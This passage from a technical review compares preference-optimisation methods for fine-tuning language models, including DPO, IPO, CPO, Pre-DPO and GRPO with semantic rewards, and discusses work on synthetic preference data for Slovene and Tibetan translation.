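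In practice, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, so the stopping point determines how far the model drifts more than $\beta$ does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has less of this problem because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps the reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

An alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability that the model's answer beats one drawn from the data, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always affects the result. The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability times $e^{g/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where $g$ is the answer's average chance of beating one drawn from the data.

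Suppose the data contain two answers equally often and the first always wins. Against a random draw, the first wins with probability 3/4, because half the time it meets the other answer and wins, and half the time it meets itself and has an even chance. The second answer's probability is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the ideal margin is $1/(2\beta)$, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

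Here are the ideal margins of the two methods for $\beta=0.1$:

| Share of comparisons won | DPO, nats | IPO, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

If three annotators happen to agree where a larger group would have split 80 to 20, IPO overshoots by 2 nats, and DPO's overshoot has no upper limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible answers. In the data, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO always gave A all the probability, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. DPO also gave no probability to any answer that never won a comparison. The researchers expect this to be common in real data, because a small dataset contains many answers that appear only once and lose.

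*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's target, which is the same for every pair, is too high when the two answers are nearly equal and too low when one is clearly better. For example, two interchangeable phrasings would have the same 5-nat target as a true date and a false one.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more serious objection. Like DPO, IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves. It therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, and it leaves more room for displacement when the pairs cover fewer answers.

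### How many pairs are enough?

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through SFT and trained it on subsets of a 63,000-pair version of UltraFeedback. They used DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad. On MT-Bench, all four methods scored highest with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs and did worse with more.

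The decline only partly fits the overfitting argument, because IPO has a finite target and still did worse with more pairs. Saeidi and colleagues suggest instead that most of the learning happens during SFT, so preference training has little left to add. Their SFT model needed few pairs because it had already learned from a large supply of reference texts, about 200,000 example conversations.

Without SFT first, DPO and IPO scored below SFT alone on MT-Bench, while CPO and KTO roughly matched it. CPO's cross-entropy term probably helps here because it trains the model to produce the chosen answers instead of only ranking them above the rejected ones. MT-Bench has 160 questions, graded by GPT-4 for general quality, so these results don't show that 1,000 pairs are enough to make answers more faithful.

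With much smaller sets of 65, 97 or 325 preference pairs, DPO hardly improved on SFT for a weak model. Feng and Yang also fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines, using 131 poems. For DPO, they used Shakespeare's lines as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The 325 pairs came from the same 65 prompts, with five rejected attempts each, so they added variety only to the rejected answers. The score also measured how many character sequences a continuation shared with Shakespeare's, which would penalise even a good sonnet in other words.

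A small set of pairs also misses many kinds of mistakes. Suppose one pair in a hundred contrasts a right date with a wrong one. A set of 65 pairs then has a 52% chance of containing no such pair, and a set of 325 has a 4% chance. With 1,000 pairs the chance is negligible, but only about ten pairs will contrast dates. If dates matter, it makes more sense to collect pairs about them than to rely on a general sample.

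### Getting more from the same prompts

When there are many prompts but few annotators, a model can generate its own preference pairs. It writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model to prefer a high-scoring answer to a low-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose each pair from up to 200 answers per prompt. When the highest- and lowest-scoring answers were always chosen, results leveled off or declined as the number of answers grew.

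The best pairs usually set an answer scoring two standard deviations above the average against one scoring two standard deviations below it. These pairs gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 percentage points higher than with pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When the rejected answer scored one standard deviation above average, the win rate was only 34.6%. A simple way to approximate the best pairs is to take the highest-scoring of all the answers and the lowest-scoring of a random five.

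If a project keeps only pairs with large score gaps, fidelity could suffer. A reward model scores overall quality, so it may score an otherwise good answer with one wrong date only slightly below the correct version, and the project would then discard that pair. As with similar pairs in general, the project would need a scorer that checks the fact itself.

Another option is to use the same pairs twice. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs preference training once, then trains the original model again with the resulting model as the reference. In the second run, a pair starts with more than DPO's usual weight of 0.5 if the model learned it in the first run, and less if the model failed on it. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair would start at 0.73 if the first run gained 10 nats on it and at 0.27 if the first run lost 10 nats.

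On average, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points without any new data. It should help with wrongly labelled pairs, which are hard to fit in the first run. But rare facts are also hard to fit, so the method may favour general habits of style over facts. Pan and colleagues used the prompts or pairs of UltraFeedback, and it is not yet known whether a few hundred pairs would give the same gain.

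### Preference pairs for small languages

Slovene has too little good text for many purposes, and no one had collected preference pairs for translation into it. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, built about 35,000 of them without annotators. Two models with 9 billion parameters, GaMS and EuroLLM, translated English Wikipedia and news articles, and programs picked the better version:

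| Difference between the two translations | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| COMET scores more than 0.05 apart | 55% |
| One is in the wrong language | 22% |
| One begins with an unwanted label such as "Slovene translation:" | 20% |
| One breaks off early | 3% |

They then trained GaMS on these pairs with DPO. On new Wikipedia articles, the share of translations in the wrong language or incomplete fell from 13% to 0.8%. Among the articles that all the tested models translated without such errors, GaMS's average COMET score over Wikipedia and news rose from 0.698 to 0.735, compared with 0.695 for EuroLLM.

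The fall in gross errors is convincing, because a simple program can recognise them. The COMET gain is weaker evidence, since more than half of the training pairs were chosen using the same kind of metric. On SloBench, a public test with hidden reference translations, average BLEU rose only from 27.7 to 28.1, and EuroLLM remained ahead with 29.3. SloBench uses single sentences, on which the original model made fewer gross errors.

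The method requires a minimum difference of 0.05 because COMET is noisy. Suppose the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.04. The measured difference will have the wrong sign 40% of the time if the true difference is 0.01, but only 11% of the time if it is 0.05. A metric is likely to be noisier in a language with less data than Slovene, and compensating with a stricter threshold leaves fewer pairs. The method also requires two models that can already translate into the language.

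Translating existing preference pairs avoids the need for a judge in the small language. In *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), GPT-5 translated 3,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali, which left 2,700 per language for training. The labels still come from the English answers, so a label no longer matches if the translation corrects the rejected answer's mistake or adds one to the chosen answer. The paper also describes CLO, a method that treats an answer in the target language as chosen and an English one as rejected. When the two answers mean the same thing, the pair teaches the model only which language to write in.

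### A semantic reward for Tibetan

The most direct test of a semantic objective in a language with little training data is *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. It argues that SFT on narrow data teaches the model to copy wording and makes it forget other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax, and that rewarding meaning should do less harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news articles.

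Training began with two passes of SFT on 5,000 examples, so that the model could at least write in the right script. It continued with one pass of GRPO over the remaining data, with eight outputs per input. The reward combined the output's embedding similarity to the reference text (weight 1.5) with a check that the output didn't mix languages (weight 1). For translation, this raised BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45 and similarity from 0.56 to 0.72. Headlines improved less, with similarity rising from 0.58 to 0.64.

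The researchers then compared the result with a model that had SFT on all the data. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote them, and CMRC, a Chinese reading test, measured what the models had kept of their Chinese:

| Measure | Translation, full SFT | Translation, reward | Headlines, full SFT | Headlines, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU or ROUGE-L) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
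| Similarity to the reference | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Preferred by the judge | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading, average score | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

In translation, SFT beat the reward-trained model even on similarity, which the latter had trained on directly. Most of the translation data were image descriptions, a narrow kind of text with fairly predictable reference wording, so copying that wording works well. An article can have many good headlines, and the judge, GPT-5.2, rated the reward-trained model's headlines better more often, although they shared fewer words with the references. If GPT-5.2 judged all 621 test articles, the reward-trained model won about 318 comparisons and lost 218, too large a gap to be chance. We would expect this pattern across the two tasks if a semantic reward helps mainly when there are too few references per input. But no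 Tibetan readers checked the judgments, and it is uncertain how well GPT-5.2 reads Tibetan.

### Transfer and the choice of reward

The researchers also tested whether the translation models had learned Tibetan in a way that carries over. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 headline examples:

| Starting point | ROUGE-L | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.159 | 0.470 |
| After translation training with full SFT | 0.194 | 0.546 |
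| After translation training with the reward | 0.192 | 0.569 |

The reward-trained model no longer trailed in word overlap and was slightly ahead in similarity, so SFT's large lead in translation was at least partly specific to that dataset. But the difference of 0.023 is small, and if the encoder that supplied the reward also measured similarity here, its scores may be biased towards a model trained on them.

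Swapping the reward, with everything else the same, gave these similarities in translation:

| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

The table doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that rewards for surface form hold the model back. The model started at a similarity score of 0.559, so rewarding BLEU with a language check achieved half of the full gain without measuring meaning. Adding embedding similarity to that reward made the result slightly worse. The language check had by far the largest effect, because without it the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The table reports only similarity, so a reward for similarity was always likely to score highest.

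### Did the reward prevent forgetting?

The reward-trained translation model retained more of its Chinese ability, but the reward may not be the reason, because SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high and made three passes over the data instead of one. Smaller and fewer updates usually cause less forgetting under any objective. A fairer control would train SFT at a lower learning rate, stop when it reached the reward-trained model's BLEU of 0.45, and then compare the Chinese scores.

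The researchers have one piece of evidence against this explanation. On Chinese passages, the average KL divergence from the original model was almost the same after full SFT (0.040) as after training with the reward (0.041), so the reward-trained model had not simply stayed closer to the original. But the divergence was higher (0.047) after the initial SFT on only 5,000 examples, so it evidently doesn't track the amount of training very well.

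The claim of "near-zero forgetting" is too strong in any case. The comparison gives no CMRC score for the original model, so we can't tell from that reading test how much either model lost. But the loss on Chinese passages rose from 2.61 nats before training (perplexity 13.6) to 2.85 after training with the reward (17.3) and 3.25 after full SFT (25.8). The reward-trained model's loss therefore rose by a little over a third as much as the SFT model's.

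It also used far more data than the 5,000 examples. GRPO ran on about 90,000 further translation examples, each with a reference text, so both methods drew on the same supply of parallel text. The encoder that computed the reward also needed its own Chinese–Tibetan parallel text. A language with only 5,000 sentence pairs would have neither the extra examples for GRPO nor the parallel text for the encoder.

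The comparison omits DPO, although it would have been easy to include. GRPO already scored eight outputs per input, and the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs could have formed a preference pair. Adding DPO would have separated the effect of the semantic score from the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Which method for which shortage

| Shortage | Method to try first | What it still requires |
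|---|---|---|
| Few texts | A short round of SFT on a strong base model | Held-out texts that reveal when to stop |
| One reference per input, fixed terminology | CPO against the model's own output | References that people have approved |
| One reference per input, many good wordings | SFT, then a semantic reward | A scorer that works in that language, and a language check |
| Few preference pairs, many prompts | DPO on the model's own scored answers | A scorer that detects the errors that matter |
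| Few preference pairs, no reliable scorer | SFT on good answers, then a short run of IPO or CPO | Pairs about the mistakes to be fixed |

SFT appears so often because preference training and semantic rewards both depend on a model that can already write acceptable answers. With few texts and no scorer, SFT may be all a project can use. The case for IPO in the last row is mostly mathematical, since it did no better than DPO without SFT in the experiments with Mistral. IPO also needs the same care about answers that the pairs don't cover. A project with 300 pairs and a budget for more annotation would probably gain most from asking two or three people about each doubtful pair, because a split vote gives even ordinary DPO a finite target.
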